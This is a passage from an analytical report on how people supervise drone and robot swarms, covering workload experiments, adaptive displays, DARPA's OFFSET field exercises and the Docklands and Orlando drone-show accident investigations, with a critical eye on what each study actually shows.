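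Neither reading fits the table well. People with only the poor images got more than a quarter of their classifications wrong, so there was plenty of room for improvement, and the option of better images halved the error rate. But the group with that option got through nine percent fewer images, probably because it had to wait for the better ones, so it found no more casualties. A faster radio link might have given it the same accuracy without the delay.

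People requested a better image for 47 percent of the targets they classified. They classified 88 percent of those targets and 86 percent of the rest correctly, which suggests they answered the easy ones immediately and requested better images of the hard ones. However, in 31 of the 49 cases where this group dismissed a real casualty, the person had requested a better image.

Which group did better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If there are few rescue teams, 113 false alarms are much worse than 37. The paper reports similar overall performance, but its score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. With equal weights, the group with better images would have scored higher.

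The higher workload may have come more from deciding when to make requests and keeping track of pending ones than from looking at sharper pictures. Workload ratings usually fell in the vehicle-choice experiments, where extra information appeared immediately and left operators less to work out themselves. The evidence for the higher workload is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treats 240 questionnaires as independent although each person filled in two.

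### Five, ten and fifteen drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of drones. Six experienced pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature 3D city where simulated drones inspected the outside of five buildings. The drones flew by themselves, but the pilots could reroute them or take over one at a time, for instance when a drone lost its GPS position. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times to ask SAGAT questions.

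| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss of awareness about the drones occurred as the fleet grew from five to ten. Part of it may reflect harder questions, since one was how many drones had stopped, and larger fleets had more GPS faults to count. Output per drone dropped at 15 drones, but this may be because they were running out of work, having covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points.

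With only six pilots, their accounts of how they coped are more informative than the averages. They had time to improve the plan with five drones, but with 15, one pilot said, "my priority is to keep everyone safe", and several left the drones alone until an alert came. Two suggested controlling the drones in groups, for example one group per building. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants similarly managed three drones fairly easily, found more than six harder, and coped better when they could direct teams of drones.

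Operators who work from alerts need different information from those improving a plan. They need to know which drone has a problem, what it is and how soon it matters. The display can keep routine progress in the background. These operators also depend heavily on the software to recognise problems.

### One vanished drone

The size of a swarm can also change during a mission. Hunt and colleagues tested whether the previous size affects how hard the present one feels. Their experiment worked as follows:

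1. The participant watched a seven-second clip of drones flocking across a map. Each drone was red, blue, green or yellow.
2. Between two and four seconds into the clip, one drone vanished.
3. The participant reported its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7.
4. The next clip showed the same number of drones, or more, or fewer.

In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones changed by two at a time or stayed the same. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of 4, 8, 12 or 16. The researchers compared each rating with the rating for the same number of drones when the number had not changed.

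Workload was at or above this baseline after small decreases in swarm size, and at or below it after small increases. Twelve drones could therefore feel harder to watch after a clip with 14 than after another clip with 12. The pattern was still visible with changes of four drones, began to disappear at eight and was gone at 12. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but people identified the missing drone less often after an increase of eight or more.

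Hunt and colleagues explain the pattern as a lingering effect of earlier effort, which a large change removes by giving the operator a mental reset. The evidence for this reset is weak. The samples are small, and the paper gives standard errors but no significance tests. The hypothesis was also different in a preprint of the paper, which predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline. The results showed the opposite, yet Hunt and colleagues report in both versions that the results support their hypothesis.

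The ratings might also lag because participants repeat their previous answer when the next clip looks much the same, and reconsider only when the number of drones has obviously changed. That would produce the same pattern without any leftover fatigue.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones a few at a time and using larger changes to clear the residue. Adding drones gradually seems harmless, but large increases are harder to justify because participants described them as stressful and became less accurate.

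The task is also very different from real supervision. Software could often flag a lost drone, as the paper acknowledges, so operators shouldn't have to find one by remembering colours. The experiment measures how well people keep track of many moving objects, and its results support automating that tracking more than they support any particular display.

### Arousal and the sense of time

The task also feels harder with more robots when the robots are real. In *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), 18 people each sat beside a small arena with 15 wheeled robots. Between one and 15 of the robots wandered at random while the others stood still. Participants used a single button, which made the moving robots spin and change direction, to keep them inside the arena for one, three or five minutes.

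People rated the task as more difficult and more emotionally arousing when more robots were moving, but their ratings of how pleasant it was did not change significantly. Part of the added difficulty came from the task's design, because with 15 robots, one is more often about to leave the area, and the button that turns it back also turns others that were heading the right way.

People felt that time passed more slowly with one moving robot than with any larger number, and they were less absorbed in the task. How fast time seemed to pass did not differ significantly between three and 15 robots. The number of robots also had no effect on people's estimates of how many minutes a trial had lasted.

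The last result conflicts with an earlier experiment. In *Effects of Human-Swarm Interaction on Subjective Time Perception*, Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2023) found that time seemed to pass faster with larger swarms and more slowly with slower robots. According to CORDIS's *Does time fly when working with robots?*, that study used one, five or 15 robots at two speeds, and the number of robots affected estimates of duration. In the later study, all 15 robots were always in view, which could explain the difference.

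An operator with a distorted sense of time could misjudge how long ago a drone last reported or the swarm received a command, and so interrupt the swarm before it has settled or wait too long. The display can remove most of that risk by showing the elapsed time.

### What the sensors estimate

If workload varies with the number of robots and with what came before, a display could in principle adjust to it. The software first needs an estimate that doesn't interrupt the operator, and each of the usual signals measures something slightly different:

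- In recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), the theta frequency band typically grows stronger as a task gets harder, and the alpha band weaker. Movement disturbs the signal.
- Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and measures how much the blood absorbs. Active brain tissue needs more oxygen, so changes in oxygenated blood indicate how hard the front of the brain is working. The signal is slow, which suits it to a general state rather than a reaction to a single event.
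- Heart-rate measures, including the variation between beats, indicate arousal, which may come from effort, excitement or fear.
- Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, including light from the screen.

Some physiological signals of workload rise with difficulty and then fall. *Dynamic Difficulty Using Brain Metrics of Workload* (Afergan, Peck and colleagues, 2014) cites research in which blood oxygenation increased with the number of vehicles but dropped once operators had too many. Variation in heartbeat can follow a similar curve. A middling value might therefore come from an operator who is comfortably busy or from one who has given up, and the two need opposite treatment.

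### What the software hides or hands over

The software can hide information, hand work to someone else or draw attention to something the operator has missed. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested mainly the first approach with 12 student air traffic controllers. They used short easy and hard exercises to set each student's threshold on an EEG index of mental workload. Whenever the index went above that threshold, the radar screen hid non-critical alarms and aircraft that would not enter the student's sector. It also highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision alerts more conspicuous.

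The software made the changes mostly during heavy traffic, and workload fell. It hid some things and highlighted others at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Lower workload is also not the same as safer control, especially when there is less on the screen to worry about.

Afergan and colleagues instead had software add or remove drones according to the fNIRS signal. Participants steered three to seven simulated drones around moving no-fly zones and made 35 percent fewer errors than in a baseline condition. The software acted only when confidence in its estimate was high, and it removed a drone only if the drone's path was clear, so that none vanished while it needed attention. Participants knew that drones would pass between them and other operators. In a real control room, those operators would need time to take on the extra drones.

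Adapting the display to the operator's workload is still mostly a proposal for swarms. *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Abioye, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned interface that merges drones and tasks into heat maps when workload is high. The researchers tried the sensor on only one person, a member of their team, and had not yet connected it to the display. Brain activity tended to increase with both the individual display and the heat map, which doesn't show that switching between them would help. They note that the algorithms would need calibrating for each user.

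An eye tracker can be used to add information rather than remove it. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most with military training, protected a simulated convoy with three drones. A message or a blinking box appeared if a student did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. Students scored better overall with these cues, but the improvement appeared only in those who had first done the mission without them.

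Practice could explain this. Students who got the cues second had both practice and cues helping them in the same mission, while those who got the cues first had practice helping them in the mission without cues. If practice and cues helped about equally, the students who got the cues first would perform about the same in both missions, which is roughly what happened. The cues were also compared only with no cues, so the result doesn't show that an eye tracker works better than giving everyone the same alerts. In addition, 88 percent of students reported not noticing the cues, which makes it harder to know how the cues worked.

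Too little work can also be a problem. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from EEG and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation to match.

### Hiding the cause of the overload

The main objection to hiding information is that it may hide the very problem that is overloading the operator. Suppose five of 50 drones stop responding and the operator starts checking them one by one. The sensor registers high workload, and the software replaces the individual drones with a heat map. The screen is now simpler, but the five drones appear only as a faint patch of colour, and the operator has lost track of which ones had already been checked. Abioye and colleagues raise a related concern in the 2024 proposal, that abstraction may make the swarm's actions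 harder to explain and so reduce trust.

Aricò's rule of keeping critical alarms and Afergan's rule of removing only drones with a clear path both reduce this danger, but only if the software can identify what is critical. A drone with a clear path but a failing sensor would seem safe to remove. The rules also limit how much the operator's workload falls, because the drones that are safe to remove were causing the least work.

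The switch itself can disorient operators. An early version of FleetScape automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the map when a pilot selected a drone, and pilots complained that they lost their sense of the wider mission. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler movement. Software might also switch repeatedly. If workload stays raised for a while after a small reduction, as the ratings in Hunt's first study suggest, software that removes two drones may still detect overload and remove two more.

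A safer design would remove routine detail first, keep every unresolved fault on the screen, indicate what it has hidden, and let operators restore it. To test whether that is enough, researchers would have to place a fault among the hidden items and measure how long operators take to find it, with and without the adaptation. They could not rely on workload ratings alone, because the ratings could also fall if nobody noticed the fault.

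## Field exercises and current use

The experiments that varied swarm size and measured workload used at most 24 robots. Between 2017 and 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) that used far more. Teams led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman took cheap drones and small ground robots to army training sites built to look like towns. The goal was for up to 250 robots to scout eight city blocks for a small infantry unit.

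Printed tags represented what the robots had to find, such as hostile fighters, explosives and civilians. Some tags came with radio beacons that could "neutralise" a nearby robot, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the Raytheon team's last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their answer to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, is "Yes!" They call the robots a true swarm. In this report's terms, the robots were closer to a fleet, because although each planned its own route, a central program called the dispatcher assigned their tasks.

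### The virtual sand table

The commander could not see the robots directly and worked in a virtual-reality headset. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, describe what it showed. The commander looked down on a 3D model of the town, like a general at a sand table, and could turn, move or enlarge it with hand controllers. The information was in several places:

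- **On the model:** each robot was a small figure. Coloured markers showed whether its reports were current, whether it had a task and whether it was struggling to find a path. Robots with the same task shared a colour.
- **On pointing at a robot:** its battery level, radio link, equipment, current task and planned route appeared.
- **Always in view:** the commander saw the number of robots of each type, the state of the data link and urgent messages.
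- **To the sides:** one panel listed the tasks in progress and another the hazards.

Most of this is SAT Level 1 information, though the planned route provides a small part of Level 3. The system gave few explanations. When a task failed, for example, a synthetic voice announced "Surveil failed" without giving the cause. The designers later added an icon above any robot whose data showed a known type of fault, such as a path-planning error.

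The interface also left a lot out, because it received hundreds of updates a second. Tags that only helped robots navigate never appeared, and civilians appeared only when the commander moved in close. That reduced clutter, but a commander about to send robots into a real building would want to know about any civilians inside, from any distance.

In earlier exercises, the team found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the radio link was limited. Shane Clark, who led the Raytheon team, explains in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the robots sent back a label, such as "this picture is a door", and never the picture. So the commander had no image to check a label against. This mattered little at Fort Campbell because the tags were designed to be easy for software to read. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less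 reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload.

Sound was less useful than the designers had hoped. A sound for each new discovery helped when there were few discoveries but became distracting when there were many. The commander also had to talk to other people in a noisy room, and often ignored the audio.

### Commanding by plays

In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it to the situation. The interface calls its plays "tactics". The commander could have a building searched in two clicks:

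1. The commander clicks on the building and then on the command to survey it.
2. The dispatcher looks for free robots nearby with enough battery and the right cameras. It might choose four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. The drones plan their own routes and fly to the building.

Before each mission, the team combined many tactics into a plan with several phases. The commander started a phase by pressing a virtual button, which took the same effort for 10 robots as for 80.

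This worked best early in a mission. Later, more robots had broken down or lost contact, and the dispatcher didn't always detect this. It would keep choosing a robot that the commander had already seen fail, so the commander started choosing robots one by one. To do so, the commander had to move in close to the model, which put most of the other robots out of view.

Some robots appeared to ignore a command because they were still doing a higher-priority task, so the designers let the commander see each robot's task queue. Walker and colleagues conclude that they should probably have designed the controls for single robots first and built the group commands on top of them. Their experience is better evidence than the heat-map survey that operators need to see individual robots when something breaks, although nobody measured how quickly the commanders found faults.

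### The people around the commander

Only one person normally gave the robots commands, but many others kept them running. Safety spotters stood around the site, and their phones vibrated when a drone came too close. A crew changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Someone else ran the dispatcher, and a person with a Bluetooth device walked through the launch area to revive neutralised drones. The team leader told the commander what to do next, and the experimenter relayed radio messages.

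These helpers took over work that a lone operator would have had to do, but both commanders said that talking to colleagues increased their workload. One complained of a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

### How the researchers estimated workload

Adams and colleagues collected data from two commanders over 12 shifts. About every ten minutes, the experimenter asked the commander to rate five components of workload (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical) from 1 to 7. The commander also rated stress and fatigue.

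Sensors provided a second measure. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks turned each 30 seconds of data into scores for the components, and an algorithm weighted these scores equally and combined them into a total from 0 to 100, which it updated every five seconds. A total of 60 or more counted as overload.

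The method had worked in the laboratory, but several parts of it failed in the field:

- The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed value for visual workload, taken from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. A commander who was struggling to follow 90 robots by eye got the same visual score as one who was resting.
- The noise meter broke down on every shift. Even on the five shifts with good readings, these made up only 22 percent of the data. The researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average.
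- The microphone data were missing for several shifts, so the researchers again used values from the model.
- Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm could mistake for physical effort. It sometimes gave a commander who was hardly moving a physical score above 60.

The missing visual data could hide overload, and stress could be mistaken for it. The lack of visual data is a serious problem for a study of a display, and one commander attributed 35 percent of the overall workload to vision. The later *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) applied the same group's algorithm to drone pilots in a simulator and added an eye tracker.

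### When the commanders were overloaded

The algorithm classified 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 percent) as overload, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. The average estimate was 47, while the commanders' own ratings, converted to a similar scale, averaged 33.

The share of overload varied widely between shifts, and not in line with the number of robots:

| Shift | Robots | Estimates in overload |
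|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, hotel conference room | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | up to 93 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November, visitors' day | 91 real, later 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | up to 81 real, up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (one commander measured) |

The same person commanded on 11 and 14 November and was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated robots than with 93 real ones. The comparison is rough because the speech data were missing on the 11th, but it suggests either that the number of robots matters less than what the commander has to do, or that the estimates are too noisy to show the effect of the number of robots.

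On 16 November, the team wanted to keep as many robots as possible moving while visitors watched, but launching so many at once caused a traffic jam. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) explains that the launch area grew from one exercise to the next, but not always enough to give each robot more room. The commander would normally have waited for the robots to clear the jam themselves, in line with the idea of neglect benevolence. With visitors present, the commander intervened within minutes, and 16 percent of the workload estimates during the 35-minute visit were in overload.

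The highest estimate of the whole exercise came at 10:07 that day, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still blocked and whether those returning had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The day's longest overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, as the commander tried to work out how many robots were still active, neutralised or in need of new batteries. The interface marked neutralised robots individually, which was little help in finding the total. A summary such as "12 returning: 7 finished, 5 neutralised" would have answered much of what the commander needed to know at a glance.

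The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The radio network had failed, and the commander was trying to get commands through to 30 simulated robots. Later in the shift, real drones began falling in strong wind. The interface was not receiving their positions, so the commander could not recall them until the link was working again.

One commander later said "We were flying blind" about a period when the robots' reports were at least half a minute late. The same commander reported feeling "red lined" when forced to pick robots by hand. During one such shift, the commander had to launch only simulated drones, knowing that choosing a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The other commander did not recall being overloaded enough to perform worse. In the university's interview, Adams says that both answered no when asked whether they had ever felt unable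 to continue, but this account omits how close one of them felt to the limit.

### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives "Absolutely" as its answer to whether one person can supervise that many robots. Adams is more careful in the interview, calling the results a first step and not "a final solution".

On the main days of data collection, a single commander had between 81 and 93 real robots and reached 100 only with simulated ones. The simulated robots carried out their tasks automatically and never got blocked, so they added less to the commander's workload. The shift with 140 real robots had two commanders. Popular Science reports that one person directed 130 real robots, which does not match any shift in the workload study.

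The meaning of "supervise" is even less clear. A fan-out figure depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable, and the study did not set one. It reports that the commanders completed their missions, whereas Walker and colleagues say only that the commanders achieved at least some of the objectives each time. Nobody tested the commanders' situation awareness or counted the faults they missed. Walker and colleagues note that many robots that seemed idle had failed without the commander knowing.

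Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. When a task failed to appear on the display during the windy shift, the commander repaired the software on the spot, which few operators could do.

The exercises also had no second display to compare with the headset. The number of tactics per shift rose from 33 in the fourth exercise to 147 in the sixth, and Walker and colleagues attribute the increase to improvements in the interface. But the sixth exercise also had more robots and lasted longer, and the commanders had more practice.

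The exercises show that a highly trained person, with a crew and a good plan, can send out about 90 real robots and redirect them for hours, a result no laboratory experiment could have produced. It is still unknown whether the person could also keep track of all 90.

### Three jobs instead of one

The Northrop Grumman team's interface, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divides the work differently, among three kinds of user. The commander needs to know where friendly and hostile forces are and how the plan is going. The operator needs the same information and a way to give commands, which in this system meant drawing symbols on a map. The "health engineer" looks after individual robots and needs their logs, component faults and routes.

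The designers gave most of the screen to the map and put the list of robots in a panel beside it. They replaced 3D models of the robots with flat icons because the models had no clear advantage. Buildings had a checkerboard pattern until a robot confirmed they were there, a simple way to show uncertainty. Less helpfully, the paper gives orange for both a "killed" robot and one that has not reported for seven seconds, even though an operator may need to search for one and only wait for the other.

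This division might solve the late-mission problem in the Raytheon exercises, where the commander also had to do the health engineer's job. But the paper describes a design and reports no experiment comparing three people with separate views to one person who sees everything.

### Use in 2026

Armed forces now want this kind of control outside exercises. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which the US Department of War announced on 19 November. In January, the department had invited companies to demonstrate software that would let one operator "task, manage and understand" different makes of uncrewed vehicle. An official in the programme says the team is building capabilities that "cut operator workload". Testing whether the software achieves this aim would require measurements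 like those at Fort Campbell, with the visual part of workload included.

Ukraine already uses a simpler system at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights in which the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one at a time and fly without GPS, which the enemy can jam. The operator watches them all in one interface, switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. In this report's terms, this is a centrally planned fleet, like the drone shows whose crashes investigators have examined.

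According to the ministry, one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry gives no number of deliveries, drones or losses, and does not say what else changed that month, so we can't conclude that the interface caused the gain. The picture with the announcement, which may be the operator's actual display, shows a map with the drones on their planned routes, the home point, and readings for altitude and voltage. A drone without GPS has to estimate its position in some other way, so the operator would also need to know how far off that estimate might be.

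Manual control at the end creates a queue, as in Cummings and Mitchell's version of the fan-out formula. If each drone needs three minutes of manual control and the drones arrive two minutes apart, the second drone waits one minute and the fifth waits four, perhaps within range of enemy fire. A voltage reading shows roughly how much charge is left, but an operator deciding which drone to take next would find it more useful to see when each drone will arrive and how many minutes it can wait.

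## Accident investigations: what the screen showed and what the operator missed

Nobody at Fort Campbell counted the faults that the commanders missed, but accident investigators start from a missed fault and work back to what was on the screen. They have done this for two drone light shows, both flown by centrally planned fleets. At Docklands in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, 427 of 500 drones ended up in the harbour. At Lake Eola in Orlando on 21 December 2024, drones collided during a holiday show and one hit a seven-year-old boy.

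### Docklands, second by second

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its reconstruction of the Docklands accident in July 2025 as *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (an RPA is a remotely piloted aircraft). The evidence was unusually good because the pilot had recorded the ground control station's screen and the crew's voices from 50 minutes before launch.

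The drones could cope with wind of up to 8 metres per second. The crew's last reading, taken at ground level 13 minutes before launch, was 7. The pilot said the wind would probably be stronger at the show's altitude, and the copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. The pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show clear of a boat's mast, which the ATSB thinks would have taken someone familiar with the software about five. The harbour authority had allowed only a 15-minute closure, so the crew couldn't wait for calmer air. The pilot answered "terrified" when the copilot read out the last item on the checklist, which was about the pilot's confidence.

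| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch, and a ten-second countdown begins. |
| 18:30:36 | The pilot notices "toilet bowling", or drones circling instead of holding still. |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot counts more than 50 position errors on the screen. |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them. |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet starts to move towards the show area over the water. |
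| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others. |
| 18:31:36 | The copilot says to pause the show. |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any drones. |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone. The first autopilot failure appears. |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The station loses contact with almost 400 drones. |

A wind reading on the screen reached the drones' limit about 25 to 45 seconds before the fleet left the launch area. (The ATSB's times for the wind and for the errors do not quite agree.) The crew had only that long to stop the show before conditions got much worse. Once the fleet was moving, the reading climbed from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds, so the successful order to hold position came close to the peak. According to the manufacturer, Damoda, the motors could no longer provide enough lift,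 and the drones sank while trying to hold position.

The pilot had only half a minute to think because the fleet moved off automatically, without waiting for confirmation. The drone show company has since added points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. Stopping above the launch site would have given the pilot minutes to think, since the batteries last at least 16 minutes in a show. But the drones were already struggling to hold position there, so a long wait would also have been risky.

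### Held, displayed, alerted and known

The station can hold a piece of data without displaying it, and display it without alerting anyone. The operator may also not know where to look. At Docklands, information got stuck at different points along this path:

| Information | On the screen | Alert | What the crew did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind at the drones | A reading in the top right corner | None | Nothing, because neither knew it was there |
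| Drones out of position | A blue box for each drone | Blue meant "monitor only" | Noticed the errors but did not connect them with the wind |
| Autopilot failures | A red box for each drone | Red meant "act now" | Tried to bring the drones back one by one |
| Location of each drone | A map, hidden behind a status window | None | Watched the sky |
| Commands that failed to reach drones | A pop-up message | The pilot had to acknowledge it | Repeated the order to hold position |
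| Wind at show height before launch | Nothing, because no drone had flown there | None | Discussed it, then launched |

The station calculated the wind from the drones' lean, motor speed and distance from their planned positions. The wind reading stayed in the same place on the screen throughout the flight. A software update had added it about three months earlier, but the company gave its pilots no formal training on the update. At least one other pilot there knew about the reading. The company's regular proficiency checks would not have made up for the missing training quickly, because an active pilot could go two years between them.

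The position errors were a different problem, because the screen presented them as separate minor faults, which hid the condition of the whole fleet. The software coded a drone as out of position once it was more than 0.8 metres from its target, and the pilot was supposed to step in only if the distance kept growing. That rule is sensible for one drone in a gust. But within about 45 seconds of the first take-off, 123 drones had shown errors, and so many at once suggests a common cause. A single line would have been more useful: "123 of 500 drones out of position. Wind 9.9 m/s, limit 8."

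The screen was still misleading after the pilot stopped the show. Most of the drones had an L beside them, for "loiter", when the station lost contact. The letter correctly showed their mode, but the pilot could easily have taken it to mean that they were holding position when they were actually losing height. A display should show whether a robot is managing to carry out a command as well as whether it has received it, and "L, losing height" would have been enough here.

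### Would an alert have helped?

The ATSB counted the crew's ignorance of the wind reading as a contributing factor in the accident. It classed the lack of a wind alert as a safety issue, but did not find that it contributed. It reasoned that because the pilot didn't know about the reading, an alert would have had to reveal both the reading and that the wind was over the limit. No such alert existed, so investigators could not determine whether one would have worked. The ATSB recommended that Damoda add an alert, and the company replied that this was technically possible and under consideration.

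The bureau's news release, *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), makes the distinction easy to miss by putting alerting in the headline.

The ATSB's caution makes sense for an alert that only makes the number flash, since someone who had never noticed the number might not understand it. An operator could understand a spoken warning such as "wind above limit" without knowing the screen, so it would probably have worked better.

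The crew might not have acted on a wind warning. The pilot and copilot both said afterwards that they would have ended the show if they had known the wind was over the limit. But they had launched despite the pilot's doubts, and the pilot warned bystanders about falling drones 38 seconds before first trying to stop the fleet. The ATSB thinks the pilot probably felt under pressure to go ahead. The client was waiting for a decision, the company's new chief executive had come to watch, and the copilot was senior to the pilot in the company. A warning might have given the pilot a reason to resist that pressure, or the pilot might have continued the show, hoping the gust would pass.

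It is also unclear what the pilot should have done. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so calling them all back at once would probably have caused collisions. Landing them on the spot would have brought ten layers of drones down on the launch site. The ATSB did not estimate how many drones an earlier stop would have saved.

### Orlando: green before launch

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave its first account of the Orlando accident in an *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Events unfolded in this order:

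1. About five of the 500 drones did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and all 500 were on the network about five minutes before the show.
2. The crew rebooted the whole fleet to make it "show ready". Everything then showed green except two drones, which the crew took out of the show.
3. The pilot launched the rest, and the layers of drones rose unevenly.
4. As the drones lit up and moved towards their first picture, some collided and fell. One flew towards the audience.
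5. The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show, and they landed safely.

Investigators then learned that the crew had never sent the file with the final flight paths, and that the show was not properly centred. According to the company's logs, the show was also rotated by seven degrees. The boy needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

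The NTSB has since completed its investigation, and its final findings put more emphasis on where the show was positioned. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local television report on the findings, says the show centre entered in the software was about five metres off, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. Several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the centre of the show over the drones' launch site. WFTV does not mention the unsent file, so it's unclear how much that contributed.

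A small error in the centre could send drones across one another. In a made-up example, ten drones stand in a row, one metre apart, but the software places the row five metres too far to the right and gives each flight path to the nearest free drone. The five drones on the right get the paths that seem to start where they are standing. The other five paths seem to start beyond the right-hand end of the row, so the five drones on the left have to cross over to reach them. If the screen drew a line from each drone to its first position, the pilot would see five long lines running across the row.

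The rotation would be harder to spot. Turning a show by seven degrees moves a point ten metres from the centre by only 1.2 metres, but it moves a point 150 metres away by about 18 metres. A pilot who checked the layout near the launch site might see almost nothing wrong. WFTV reports that the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

### What "green" covered

The NTSB's preliminary report does not list the checks behind the green status. If they covered only each drone's own condition, such as its battery, sensors and connection, green could have been accurate for every drone, including any with the wrong flight path. But a pilot who sees green on 498 drones will naturally take it to mean that the show is ready.

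A better display would show what it had checked, for example "498 drones healthy, final flight paths not sent". It could also compare the show file with the drones' positions on the ground. The Docklands station had each drone's position to within centimetres. If the Orlando station had similar data, software could have calculated that the drones were about five metres from where the show file put them, and blocked the launch. The NTSB's finding of probable cause attributes the error to the pilot, who was responsible for the position, but for a designer it matters as much that the software accepted the error.

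WFTV also reports that when the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. The other two may be the ones the crew removed, in which case the mismatch did no harm. Either way, a count of drones with the latest update would help the pilot, just as a count of drones still reporting helps during a flight.

### Different failures, different remedies

The Docklands crew had plenty of warnings but no clear action to take, while the Orlando crew's screen looked reassuring even though the show was in the wrong place. More alerts about individual drones would not have helped either crew. The Docklands crew needed software that combined hundreds of small errors into one message about the fleet, and the Orlando crew needed a check of the plan against the actual launch site before takeoff.

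A third kind of failure can occur when a robot's own data is wrong. The AAIB, which investigates air accidents in the UK, reports that one of 540 drones at a show in Durham in March 2025 climbed out of its permitted area because vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its estimates of position and height. A station that displays such estimates will show the drone in the wrong place, so the software has to check them against an independent measurement.

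In both Docklands and Orlando, a recent change had also failed to reach the people or equipment that needed it. At Docklands, the crew didn't know about the new wind reading. Five weeks before the accident, the company had also added the option of sending up a single drone to test the wind, but had not put it on the crews' checklists. In Orlando, the company had cut the buffer of its geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, from five metres to one 12 days before the accident. WFTV reports that the pilot had not updated the laptop. A display could partly address this by listing new features and out-of-date settings at start-up, although a busy crew might dismiss the list without reading it.

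Once drones started to collide, the Docklands pilot stopped the show, but the Orlando pilot let it run, judging that pausing it and recovering the drones would be more dangerous. Both had to work out the consequences in their heads. SAT Level 3 covers forecasts of these consequences, such as how many drones would probably collide if they all returned at once. Neither investigation describes a display with this kind of forecast.

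### The shows that nobody investigated

The wind reading looks obvious in the ATSB's report because investigators highlighted it on their screenshot. The pilot's screen had no highlight, and the pilot was also watching the sky and a growing list of errors. Only one of the report's seven contributing factors concerns something the crew overlooked on the screen. The others include the weather, the workload and the decision to launch, and nobody can say how much each one mattered.

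Accident investigations also lack a comparison group. The Docklands pilot had flown 32 training flights and shows with this type of drone. If the wind had gone over the limit on some of them without causing trouble, no investigator would have heard about it. Nor would anyone investigate a show that a pilot had called off after noticing the wind reading.

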